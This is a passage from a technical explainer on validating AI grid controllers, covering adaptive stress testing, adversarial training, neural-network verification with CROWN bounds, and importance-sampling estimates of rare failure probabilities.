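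INL began with a two-day workshop for utilities, vendors, regulators and researchers, where many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The Department of Energy then funded a project called AMARANTH. Working groups are to develop the test procedures. INL's August 2025 account contains no test results, scenario list or pass criteria, and none appear to have been published since. TAIGR is therefore still a plan for testing, and a vendor's participation would not be evidence that its controller is safe.

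Unlike most developers, INL has a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kV. Engineers there could give a controller a faulty meter or a badly set relay and observe how real equipment responds. They could not reproduce a cascade across several provinces without connecting the hardware to a simulation of the wider grid, which would again depend on the relay settings someone had entered.

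## Searching for the conditions that break a controller

Even with the right relay settings in the simulator, a tester can run only a small share of the possible disturbances. Suppose the reactor controller on the 400 kV grid can handle a plant trip, a meter that reads low or a stuck reactor switch separately, but lets the voltage exceed 420 kV only when all three happen in the same run. If that combination has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any given run, 1,000 random runs have about a 1% chance of including it. Automated search uses the same 1,000 runs to test conditions more likely to cause a failure.

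### From random tests to proofs

| Method | How it chooses conditions | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | Draws them from a probability distribution | Failures are probably uncommon under that distribution |
| Optimisation | Adjusts a scenario to shrink the safety margin | This search found no failure |
| Learned adversary | Trains a policy that picks each disturbance in response to the controller | This adversary found no failure |
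| Exhaustive verification | Calculates bounds that hold for every input in a defined set | No failure exists in that set, according to the model |

Random testing is the weakest way to find a rare failure, but when it finds none, the tester still learns something about how often failures occur. The two kinds of search are much better at finding failures, but a tester learns very little from a clean result with either. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and a tester should decide which one a tool is meant to do.

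An optimiser needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. For the reactor controller, this could be 420 kV minus the peak voltage. If losing a 400 MW plant leaves a margin of 8 kV and losing a 600 MW plant leaves 4 kV, the optimiser tries a larger plant next, although neither run failed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that such methods can handle much larger systems than proofs can, but generally cannot prove that there are no failures. It also objects that many optimisers treat a scenario as one long list of numbers and ignore the order of events. A learned adversary uses that order, for example by tripping a plant only after the controller has connected its last reactor.

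### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. It treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the adversary is the learner and the controller under test is part of the environment:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting state.
2. Let the adversary choose a disturbance $x_t$, such as a plant trip, a meter error or nothing at all.
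3. Apply the disturbance, let the controller respond and calculate the next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. Record the probability of the disturbance, whether a limit has broken, and how near the grid came to breaking one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a failure occurs or time runs out, then use the rewards to improve the adversary and start another run.

Lee and colleagues give the adversary this reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

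Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, or how far the run stayed from failure. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

Take two invented failure paths for the reactor controller, and use natural logarithms.

| Path | Disturbances, with their probabilities | Probability of the path | Sum of logarithms |
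|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plant trips (0.01), a meter reads low (0.05), a reactor switch sticks (0.02) | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 |
| B | Three large plants trip for unrelated reasons (0.001 each) | 1 in a billion | −20.7 |

Without the likelihood term, both paths receive the same reward, $R_E$, so the search does not favor either one. If the reward grew with the severity of the failure, the search would probably return path B, which would only show engineers that losing three large plants at once is bad, something they already know. With the likelihood term, path A's reward is higher by 9.2 because A is 10,000 times as likely as B. Path A also reveals a problem that engineers can fix, perhaps by adding a second meter.

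The penalty for ending a run without a failure has to be large. Suppose nothing happens for three steps, with a probability of 0.95 each, and the voltage stays 15 kV below the limit. If $R_E$ is zero and $d$ is 15, this run scores −15.2, which beats path B. An adversary that had found B but not A would learn to do nothing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) therefore adds a large constant to the penalty, such as 10,000 in one of its examples, so that even a very unlikely failure scores better than no failure.

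The ranking of the paths also depends on the probabilities the tester supplies. If the three plants in path B share a badly set relay, each of the other two might have a 50% chance of tripping after the first. Path B then has a probability of 1 in 4,000 and is 25 times as likely as path A. A tester who assumed the trips were independent would rank the two paths in the wrong order. The Iberian blackout resembled path B more than path A.

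The search can work even when the simulator is a closed program. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. They received the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and it returned to any earlier state by replaying the seeds that had led there. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far and divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. A utility could test a vendor's controller the same way without access to its code.

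Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for the most likely path on which only the new one fails. This suits a controller that engineers retrain every week, because it looks directly for problems the retraining introduced.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The search gives this limit only if it has found the most likely failure, and they warn that it can get stuck on a less likely one. The limit is also a poor guide to the total risk. If the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in a million, 50,000 others at 1 in 10 million each would add up to 0.5%.

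### Finding more than one kind of failure

Once an adversary has found a failure that scores well, small variations on it also score well, so the search may return many versions of the same event. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in simulations of cars at a crosswalk. In most of the failures, a pedestrian walked up to the leading car after it had already stopped well short of the crosswalk.

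They changed the reward for a failure so that it grows with the difference from failures already found. The program divides each path into $n$ segments, finds the average position $c^i$ in each segment, and calculates

$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^i-c_2^i\rVert$$

The reward for a new failure is proportional to its average distance $D$ from the best earlier ones. For a grid, $c^i$ could be the list of bus voltages averaged over one segment of the run, so that high voltage in the south would count as different from high voltage in the north. If $c^i$ contained only line flows, two cascades with similar flows but different voltages would look like repeats.

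Corso and colleagues also dealt with failures that no driver could have avoided. They changed the search's reward to count a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for a large enough share of the run. The ordinary search mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every collision found. Grids also have unavoidable failures, such as when a town loses its only line. The full-information optimisation that helps a tester set pass criteria can also screen out such cases.

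Newer methods try to sample the whole range of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples in many small steps, to generate disturbances that cause failures. On test problems with several kinds of failure, including a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst cases so far, each covered less than half of the failure space. The diffusion model covered more but took longer to run. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that the cross-entropy method produced too many rare kinds of failure.

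The most recent of these methods reshapes the distribution of environments and system behaviour together. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* that searching them separately is inefficient because dangerous inputs and dangerous responses are each rare, and the two rarities multiply. A diffusion model can still only learn from the simulator it samples, so it cannot find a failure that depends on a relay the simulator leaves out.

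### The 2021 tests of competition winners

The best-known test of learned adversaries on grid controllers is *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which used controllers that had won *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions in 2020. The adversary was a policy trained to lower the controller's reward in Grid2Op by disconnecting lines. It could act only once every 50 steps and on only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

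The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout across ten test scenarios, each lasting at most 864 steps (three days). The two controllers ran on different grids, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Who chose the disconnections | KAIST controller | PARL controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disconnections | 738 | 864 |
| Random choice | 55 | 104 |
| Random, weighted by line flow | 44 | 155 |
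| Learned adversary | 35 | 7 |

Random disconnections cut the KAIST controller's survival from two and a half days to less than five hours, and the learned adversary cut it by less than two hours more. A much simpler test with only random disconnections would therefore have revealed most of this weakness. For the PARL controller, that simpler test would have overstated survival about fifteenfold compared with the learned adversary.

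An adversary trained against one controller also worked against others, which suggests that it had found weaknesses in the grid and not only in one controller's policy. Scores in ordinary conditions also did not predict which controller would score higher under attack. In ordinary conditions, the KAIST controller scored 47.9 and the NANYANG controller scored 2.7, on a scale where doing nothing earns 0. Against an adversary trained on neither of them, KAIST fell to −23.1 and NANYANG only to −6.8, although KAIST still survived slightly longer.

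Pan and colleagues then used the adversary for adversarial training, in which the controller practises against harmful disturbances. The full problem is

$$\max_\theta\min_{\theta'}J(\theta,\theta')$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the controller, $\theta'$ those of the adversary and $J$ the controller's expected return. They solved an easier version, keeping one trained adversary fixed while the KAIST controller, after 100 rounds of ordinary training, trained for another 100 against it. The table again gives steps survived.

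| Disconnections during training | Tested with none | Tested with random | Tested with weighted random | Tested with learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped in every test, even the one without disconnections, where the controller completed all ten scenarios. Training with random disconnections helped much less, so the gain probably came from the choice of disturbances and not just from longer training.

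Still, 333 steps is under 28 hours out of 72. The controller had also trained against the type of adversary in the last column. A new adversary, trained against the improved controller, might find other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues left repeated rounds of such training to future work.

Later research has not settled how far adversarial training generalises. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-substation grid, confirmed that controllers still struggle in Grid2Op's adversarial settings. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* argues that adversarially trained defences still depend on the attacks used in training.

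Some of the positive results are hard to interpret. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that training with an opponent lowered rewards and made them vary less between runs. It interpreted the lower variation as a sign of robustness, although the rewards of a controller that always fails early would also vary little.

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested their controller against a rule-based opponent on a 14-bus grid with 25% extra load. With five lines out at the start, the controller survived 99 of 100 steps on average, while a grid with no controller survived 0.9. With only one line out, the controller survived 95 steps. It is odd that the grid lasted longer after losing more lines, and the paper does not explain why.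 A tester should check how the simulator applied the outages before relying on the result.

### Following bounds through a ReLU unit

Verification replaces individual runs with a calculation about all permitted inputs. The obstacle in a neural network is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a toy network with one such unit. Its input $x$ is demand as a share of its maximum, anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and its output is a generator setting $P$ in megawatts:

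$$z=5x-4,\qquad h=\max(0,z),\qquad P=120-50x+40h$$

The generator has to stay between 75 and 115 MW. As $x$ goes from 0.6 to 1, $z$ goes from −1 to 1 and $h$ from 0 to 1. Treating the ranges of $x$ and $h$ as independent gives a lowest $P$ of $120-50+0=70$ and a highest of $120-30+40=130$, so the check fails. But 130 requires $x=0.6$ and $h=1$ together, and $h$ reaches 1 only when $x$ is 1.

The CROWN method keeps track of this connection by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $h$ is never above $(z+1)/2$. Substituting this gives $P\le 60+50x$, which is at most 110. $h$ is also never below $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives $P\ge120-50x$, which is at least 70 and too low for the proof. A slope of 0.25 gives $P\ge80$, which completes the proof. A version called $\alpha$-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically.

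When straight-line bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the inputs where the ReLU switches on, here at $x=0.8$. Below that point, $P=120-50x$, which lies between 80 and 90. Above it, $P=150x-40$, which lies between 80 and 110. Both ranges are exact. If the upper limit were 105 MW, the verifier would return $x=1$ as a counter-example. If it runs out of time before the bounds are tight enough, it returns "unknown" rather than a pass or a fail.

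Splitting can require too much computation because a network with 225 ReLU units has up to $2^{225}$, or about $5\times10^{67}$, combinations of units on and off. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by discarding whole groups whose bounds are already safe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that combines these techniques, attributes the tool's speed partly to graphics processors that bound many subdivisions in parallel. Even so, the computation can grow quickly with problem size, according to the University of Vermont, where Sam Chevalier has NSF funding to develop verification for power systems.

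A proof about a surrogate also applies only to the surrogate, so it does not correct errors in how the surrogate models the physics. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), for example, uses the tool on a network that predicts whether generators will stay synchronised, allowing for uncertain loads and renewable output.

### Worst-case guarantees for AC-OPF networks

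The toy calculation becomes much harder for AC-OPF, where line flows and generator outputs depend on products of voltages. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verified neural networks for systems of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, and used the same kind of bounds to improve them during training.

Two designs were compared, a "power" network and a "voltage" network. The power network predicts generator outputs and voltages and leaves the rest of the grid to a power flow solver. None of the verifiers used could follow bounds through that iterative solver, so limits could be proved only for the generators. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give all flows and outputs, so every operating limit could be checked.

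Ordinary training penalises violations on the training cases. Worst-case training also penalises the largest violation that CROWN cannot rule out for any permitted load, averaged over all components. To keep training stable, Giraud and colleagues began with 50 rounds of ordinary training, then added the bounds on voltage and line current, and added the generator limits after round 300 of 1,000.

A binary search bounds the largest violation. The program proposes a violation size, say 0.4 per unit, and the verifier tries to prove that no permitted load causes a larger one. The upper bound drops to 0.4 only if the proof succeeds, not after a counter-example or a timeout, so the final bound is valid even when the search stops early. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

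The table gives bus voltage violations for the voltage network, in per unit. The second column shows the largest violation in 5,000 test cases after worst-case training.

| System | Largest in tests | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, worst-case training | Training hours, ordinary | Training hours, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
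| 300 buses | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 19.9 | 28.3 |

The bounds fell sharply with at most 42% more training time, but they are still far from a useful guarantee. On a 400 kV grid, a voltage violation of 0.35 per unit would be 140 kV beyond the limit. The bound on line-flow violations fell to zero on the 57-bus system and to about a seventh or less of its former value on the others. Generator bounds also stayed above zero, at 4.66 per unit of active power on the 793-bus system, or 466 MW on the usual base. Giraud and colleagues note that an operator can clamp generator settings to their limits, though the grid then has to make up the difference elsewhere.

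A smaller bound does not always mean a safer network. On the 793-bus system, worst-case training clearly made the network easier to bound, lowering the proven bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 to 0.35, but the largest violation found in tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Each network's true worst violation lies somewhere between its test result and its proven bound, and the ordinary network's bound of 53 mostly reflects how loose the calculation was.

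For the power networks, worst-case training cut the proven bound on generator voltage to 0.10 per unit or less. The published values show a 44% to 89% reduction in the bound on active power, although the text gives at least 55%. The training did not help with limits outside the proof. On the 300-bus system, the largest line-flow violation in the tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77 per unit.

### The inputs and the grid inside the proof

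These proofs cover every combination of loads in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, on a grid with one fixed topology and fixed limits. They don't cover a load at 105% or the loss of a line. Each outage changes the equations, so it needs its own proof. At 300 seconds per proof, checking a single limit for 1,000 outages would take 83 hours. The proofs also concern steady states, so they don't cover oscillations or relays.

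The proof treats likely and unlikely loads within that range the same. Loads in the training data were correlated, because neighbouring towns tend to use more power at the same time, but the verifier must also include a pattern in which every second town is at 60% and the rest are at 100%. Some of the remaining violation may come from patterns that never occur.

The voltage network also predicts voltages whose implied loads do not exactly match its input loads. After worst-case training on the 793-bus system, the average match at individual buses was 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power. A proof that the predicted voltages respect the line limits therefore applies to a somewhat different grid state from the one the real loads would produce. An operator would still need to run a power flow calculation before using the dispatch.

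A completed proof does, however, cover every case within its stated conditions, which a search can't guarantee. Suppose the upper limit in the toy network were 109 MW. The network exceeds it only when $x$ is above 0.993, one-sixtieth of the input range, so 50 random tests have a 43% chance of missing the violation. An optimiser that starts at $x=0.7$ and moves in whichever direction raises $P$ will go down to $x=0.6$, stop at 90 MW and report no failure, however many times it is run from the same start. The verifier finds the violation after one split.

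A search that finds no failures proves nothing about the conditions it did not run, but a tester can check how well the search finds faults. One way is to plant known faults, such as a relay with the wrong threshold, in copies of the controller or simulator and run the same search with the same budget. If the search finds only 4 of 20 planted faults, its clean result on the real controller is very weak evidence that the controller has no faults. If it finds 18, the clean result is stronger evidence, but only about faults that resemble the planted ones.

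## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A search can find a failure without showing whether an operator should expect it once a year or once in 10,000 years. To estimate the rate, a tester needs a probability distribution for the conditions the controller will meet, and test runs with a known relation to it. Counting the failures in an adaptive stress test would not give this rate, because the adversary learns to choose disturbances that cause failures.

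### Ordinary random testing

The simplest method draws conditions at random from the assumed distribution and counts the failures. Let $p$ be the probability that a run ends in failure. If $k$ of $n$ independent runs fail, the estimate is $k/n$. Each run counts as 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

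$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a rare failure, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $n$ is the number of runs, $p$ is the probability of failure in each run, and $np$ is the expected number of failures. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 10 million runs if the probability is 1 in 100,000.

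*A Machine-Learning-Based Importance Sampling Method to Compute Rare Event Probabilities* (Rao, Maulik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each simulation takes ten minutes. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with 10% accuracy would take two years of computing if the simulations ran one after another. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 190 years.

The probability applies to one run, so its meaning depends on what a run covers. If a run is one day on one feeder, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 means one failure every 274 years on average. A utility that installs the same controller on 1,000 feeders would have a failure about every 100 days on average.

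### When no run fails

If every run succeeds, the estimate is zero, which is hard to believe, and an upper limit is more useful. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Failure probability per run | Runs needed to estimate it within 10% | Runs without a failure needed to put the 95% limit there |
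|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 30 million |

The controller is likely to pass only if its failure probability is well below the limit. If its true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

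Both formulas require independent runs. Suppose 1,000 runs use only 20 different days of weather, and the weather largely determines whether the controller fails. The tester then has closer to 20 independent results than to 1,000, and 20 successes give an upper limit of 14% instead of 0.3%. If developers find a failure and retrain the controller, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different policy.

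### Sampling rare cases more often

Ordinary testing spends nearly all its runs on conditions that the controller handles easily. Importance sampling draws rare conditions more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for it. Let $p(x)$ now be the true probability of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails under $x$ and 0 otherwise. The overall failure probability $\mu$ is then

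$$\mu=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The second sum is an average over conditions drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it with

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every possible failure. Its variance is

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}-\mu^2\Big)$$

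The variance becomes very large if $q$ gives some failure a much lower probability than $p$ does. The ideal $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every weight would then equal $\mu$ and the variance would be zero, but a tester would need to know $\mu$ already to compute the weights.

Suppose a severe freeze occurs on one day in 10,000, and a controller fails on half of those days and on no others. Its true failure probability is then 5 in 100,000. The tester simulates 1,000 days, each with a 50% chance of a freeze. The weight is $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ for a freeze and about 2 for an ordinary day. About 250 runs fail, all of them freezes, so the estimate is about $250\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or 5 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is 5.5%, and ordinary testing would need 6.7 million runs to be as precise.

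### Sampling a union of known failures

A grid has thousands of line limits, and exceeding any one of them counts as a failure. In *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018) analyse a sampler for estimating the probability that at least one such failure occurs, and they trace the method back at least to 1983. To use it, the tester must be able to list the possible failures, calculate the probability of each, and draw conditions in which a chosen failure occurs.

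Let the events be $H_1,\dots,H_J$ with probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_J$. Their sum, $\bar\mu$, is the union bound. It is at least as large as the probability $\mu$ that one or more of the events occur, because it counts overlaps more than once. The sampler corrects for the overlaps:

1. Choose one event, with probability $P_j/\bar\mu$.
2. Draw a condition $x$ from those in which that event occurs.
3. Count how many of the $J$ events occur under $x$, including the chosen one. Call this number $S(x)$.
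4. Repeat $n$ times and multiply the union bound by the average of $1/S$.

The correction works because the sampler can reach $x$ through any of the $S(x)$ events that occur there:

$$q(x)=\sum_{j:\,x\in H_j}\frac{P_j}{\bar\mu}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{P_j}=\frac{S(x)\,p(x)}{\bar\mu}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w(x)=\frac{\bar\mu}{S(x)}$$

If two events have probabilities of 1 and 2 in a million, the union bound is 3 in a million. If both events occur in 10% of the samples and only one occurs in the rest, the average of $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of events in a sample, is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95$, and the estimate is 2.85 in a million. With 1,000 samples, its relative standard error is 0.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 14 billion runs to match that.

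Every sample contains at least one failure, and the largest weight is at most $J$ times the smallest. Owen and colleagues prove that the relative standard error never exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{J+1/J-2}{4n}}$$

They applied the sampler to a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,383 buses, of which 326 had random power. A failure meant exceeding any of 5,772 limits on the difference in voltage angle across a line. With a limit of 45 degrees and 10,000 samples, the estimated probability of failure was $3.7\times10^{-23}$, with a relative standard error of 0.24%, compared with a general upper bound of 38%. With a limit of about 26 degrees, the estimated probability was 0.002 and the relative standard error was 0.27%, so precision hardly depended on how rare the failure was.

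Even without sampling, however, the probability had to lie between that of the most likely single event, $3.6\times10^{-23}$, and the union bound, $4.2\times10^{-23}$. On three other grids, a single event accounted for so much of the probability that these two limits were nearly equal.

The calculation also depends on the DC approximation and on normally distributed power. With both, each line limit is a limit on one normally distributed quantity, so there is a simple formula for the probability of exceeding it, but there is no such formula for an AC model with relays.

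### Splitting, cross-entropy and most-likely failures

When nobody can list the failures in advance, a tester can approach them in stages. Splitting runs the simulator with the true probabilities, saves the states of the runs that come closest to failure, and starts many new runs from those states. For the reactor controller, which has to keep a 400 kV grid below 420 kV, the stages could be peak voltages of 408, 411, 414, 417 and 420 kV. If a tenth of the runs in each stage reach the next level, the failure probability is

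$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=1\text{ in }100{,}000$$

With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative standard error is about 21% if the stages are independent. Ordinary testing would need 2.2 million runs to reach the same error. The real error is larger because many restarted runs share the same history. The stages must also run one after another. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) adds that each stage may still need a huge number of runs if the grid has many possible states.

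Splitting also needs a measure that rises before the failure. A stuck reactor switch does not affect voltage until the controller tries to use it, so splitting on voltage would not favour runs with a stuck switch. If a badly set relay then raises the voltage from 407 to 425 kV in one step, the intermediate levels do not help.

The cross-entropy method instead learns a sampling distribution from the worst runs. In their 2026 work on faults in the IEEE 118-bus system, Almada and colleagues use these steps:

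1. Start with every one of the 177 lines equally likely to have the fault. Assume a true average fault duration of 0.1 seconds, but sample with an average of 1 second.
2. Simulate 200 faults and keep the 20 that cause the most overload.
3. Move the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards the lines and durations in those 20.
4. Do this 15 times, then fix the distribution and draw new faults for the weighted estimate.

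Under the assumed durations, 4.5 faults in 100,000 last more than a second, compared with 37% under the starting distribution. The small steps also help keep lines from dropping out of the sampling. A line that never appears among the worst 20 still keeps $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of its starting probability, so it would receive about 14 of the 12,500 final samples.

A third approach centres the sampling distribution on the most likely conditions that cause a failure, which grid researchers call an instanton, and weights the results. Owen and colleagues first considered a mixture of such distributions, one for each line limit. About half the samples from a distribution centred exactly on a limit fall on the safe side and are wasted. Drawing only conditions that break the chosen limit avoids this waste and keeps the weights better controlled. For failures that take several steps, the equivalent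 of an instanton is the most likely failure path, which adaptive stress testing looks for.

### Probabilities of large cascades

A cascade usually needs many unlikely outages in a row. Guo and colleagues treat it as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each new outage depends only on the current state of the grid. They then raise the outage probabilities at every stage. If component $k$ has outage probability $p_k$, the simulator uses $q_k=\eta p_k$, up to a cap, where $\eta$ is greater than 1. The weight of a whole cascade is

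$$w=\prod_{\text{stages}}\ \Big(\prod_{k\text{ fails}}\frac{p_k}{q_k}\Big)\Big(\prod_{k\text{ survives}}\frac{1-p_k}{1-q_k}\Big)$$

A modest $\eta$ has a large effect over a long cascade. With $\eta=1.5$, a path with 27 outages gains a factor of $1.5^{27}$, or about 57,000, before the correction for the components that survive.

Guo and colleagues tested this sequential importance sampling method on the IEEE 300-bus system, using a simplified version of the standard blackout model OPA. In 50,000 ordinary runs, no cascade cut off more than 1,000 MW of the 24,000 MW of demand. In contrast, 2,000 runs of the new method produced losses of up to 1,400 MW, with estimated probabilities near 1 in 100 million. For losses below 1,000 MW, the two methods gave almost the same probabilities.

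That agreement is good evidence for the method at smaller losses. The estimates for the largest losses are much less reliable, because the estimated probability of the largest sampled loss is the weight of one run divided by the number of runs. If other paths lead to losses of the same size and none of them appear in the sample, the estimate will probably be far too low.

A larger $\eta$ can make some estimates worse. At $\eta=2$, the method found losses above 2,000 MW, but its estimates for losses below 600 MW varied more than those from ordinary testing. The correction for surviving components helps explain this. Guo and colleagues treat it as close to 1, which is reasonable for a few components. But if 1,000 components each have an outage probability of 0.001 and the simulator doubles it, the correction is about 2.7 per stage. A stage with a single outage then has a weight of about 1.4,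 which means that doubling the probabilities made such stages less common in the sample.

The same trade-off appeared on a real Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 buses and 52,000 MW of demand. With 2,000 runs per estimate, the new method had one-twentieth the variance of ordinary testing for losses above 3,000 MW, but about 40% more variance for losses above 1,000 MW. Ordinary testing found no cascades with losses above 4,000 MW.

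### Overloads in the seconds after a fault

In *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025), Almada, Pagnier and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on a 32-bus model of the Israeli grid. They scored each fault by adding up the time each line was overloaded afterwards, so ten lines overloaded for one second each would score 10 seconds. In 2026 they repeated the work on the 118-bus system, once with and once without random disturbances near the fault. The table gives the estimated probability that a fault scores more than 10 seconds.

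| Grid and model | Cross-entropy samples | Estimate | Ordinary samples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli grid, 2025 | 10,000 | 0.00042 | 50,000 | 0.00041 |
| 118 buses with random disturbances, 2026 | 12,500 | 0.00212 | 50,000 | 0.00212 |
| 118 buses without them, 2026 | 12,500 | 0.0000021 | 50,000 | 0.0000019 |

On the Israeli grid, the cross-entropy method took less than a fifth of the time that ordinary runs took. The 2025 paper claims a thousandfold gain over direct simulation, so most of that gain must come from solving the equations faster. The two estimates agree closely partly by luck, because at that probability 50,000 ordinary runs contain only about 20 failures, which gives their estimate a relative standard error of about 22%.

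The last row provides no independent check, because the smallest positive result that 50,000 ordinary runs can give is one failure, or 0.00002, which is about ten times the value in the table. The 2026 paper points this out and does not count that row as evidence of accuracy. Measuring a probability of 0.0000021 to within 10% would take about 48 million ordinary runs. The paper also notes that its sample sizes leave out the 3,000 runs used to fit the sampling distribution, so the real total for each 118-bus estimate is 15,500.

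Adding the random disturbances raised the probability a thousandfold, far more than any sampling error in the table. Almada and colleagues chose the strength of those disturbances and the distribution of fault durations themselves rather than fitting them to measurements. They stress that agreement between two samplers on the same model is no evidence that the model is right. Their probabilities also assume a fault has already happened, so calculating a yearly rate would require the number of faults per year.

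### With a learned controller in the loop

None of these grid studies includes a learned controller, which would make the failures harder to describe. In the Polish model, a line limit has a simple formula because nothing responds to the random power. A learned controller might redispatch or switch a substation before the line overloads. Whether a given set of loads causes a failure then depends on the whole policy, so the tester can't calculate $P_j$ for each line in advance.

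Failures may also occur in separate ranges of operating conditions. Suppose a voltage controller fails when demand is below 40% or above 95% of its maximum. If a program fits one bell curve to both groups of failures, the curve may be centred near 70%, where the controller works well. If the program keeps only the worst runs, they may all come from one group.

Rao and colleagues use a single bell curve of this kind. They train a neural network to work backwards from a broken limit to the starting conditions that cause it, fit the curve to those conditions, and sample from it. They suggest that a mixture of several curves might do better. They tested the method only on a pair of predator-prey equations, and report an error below 1% for a probability of 3.28 in 100,000. But the reference value came from 10 million ordinary runs, which would contain about 328 failures and so have a standard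 error of 5.5%, too large to confirm an accuracy of 1%.

Retraining can then change the conditions under which the controller fails. If the new policy handles low demand but fails at 70%, a sampling distribution fitted to the old policy will put few runs near 70%. The estimated failure rate may fall sharply even though the controller has become less safe. A tester therefore has to refit the sampling distribution after each retraining.

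It is easier to list disturbances than failures, and the union sampler can use them. Owen and colleagues show that it also works for any failure that can happen only when at least one listed event occurs. The tester lets the disturbances be the events $H_j$, runs the controller on each sample, and calculates

$$\hat\nu=\frac{\bar\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f(x_i)}{S(x_i)}$$

where $\hat\nu$ is the estimated probability that the controller fails.

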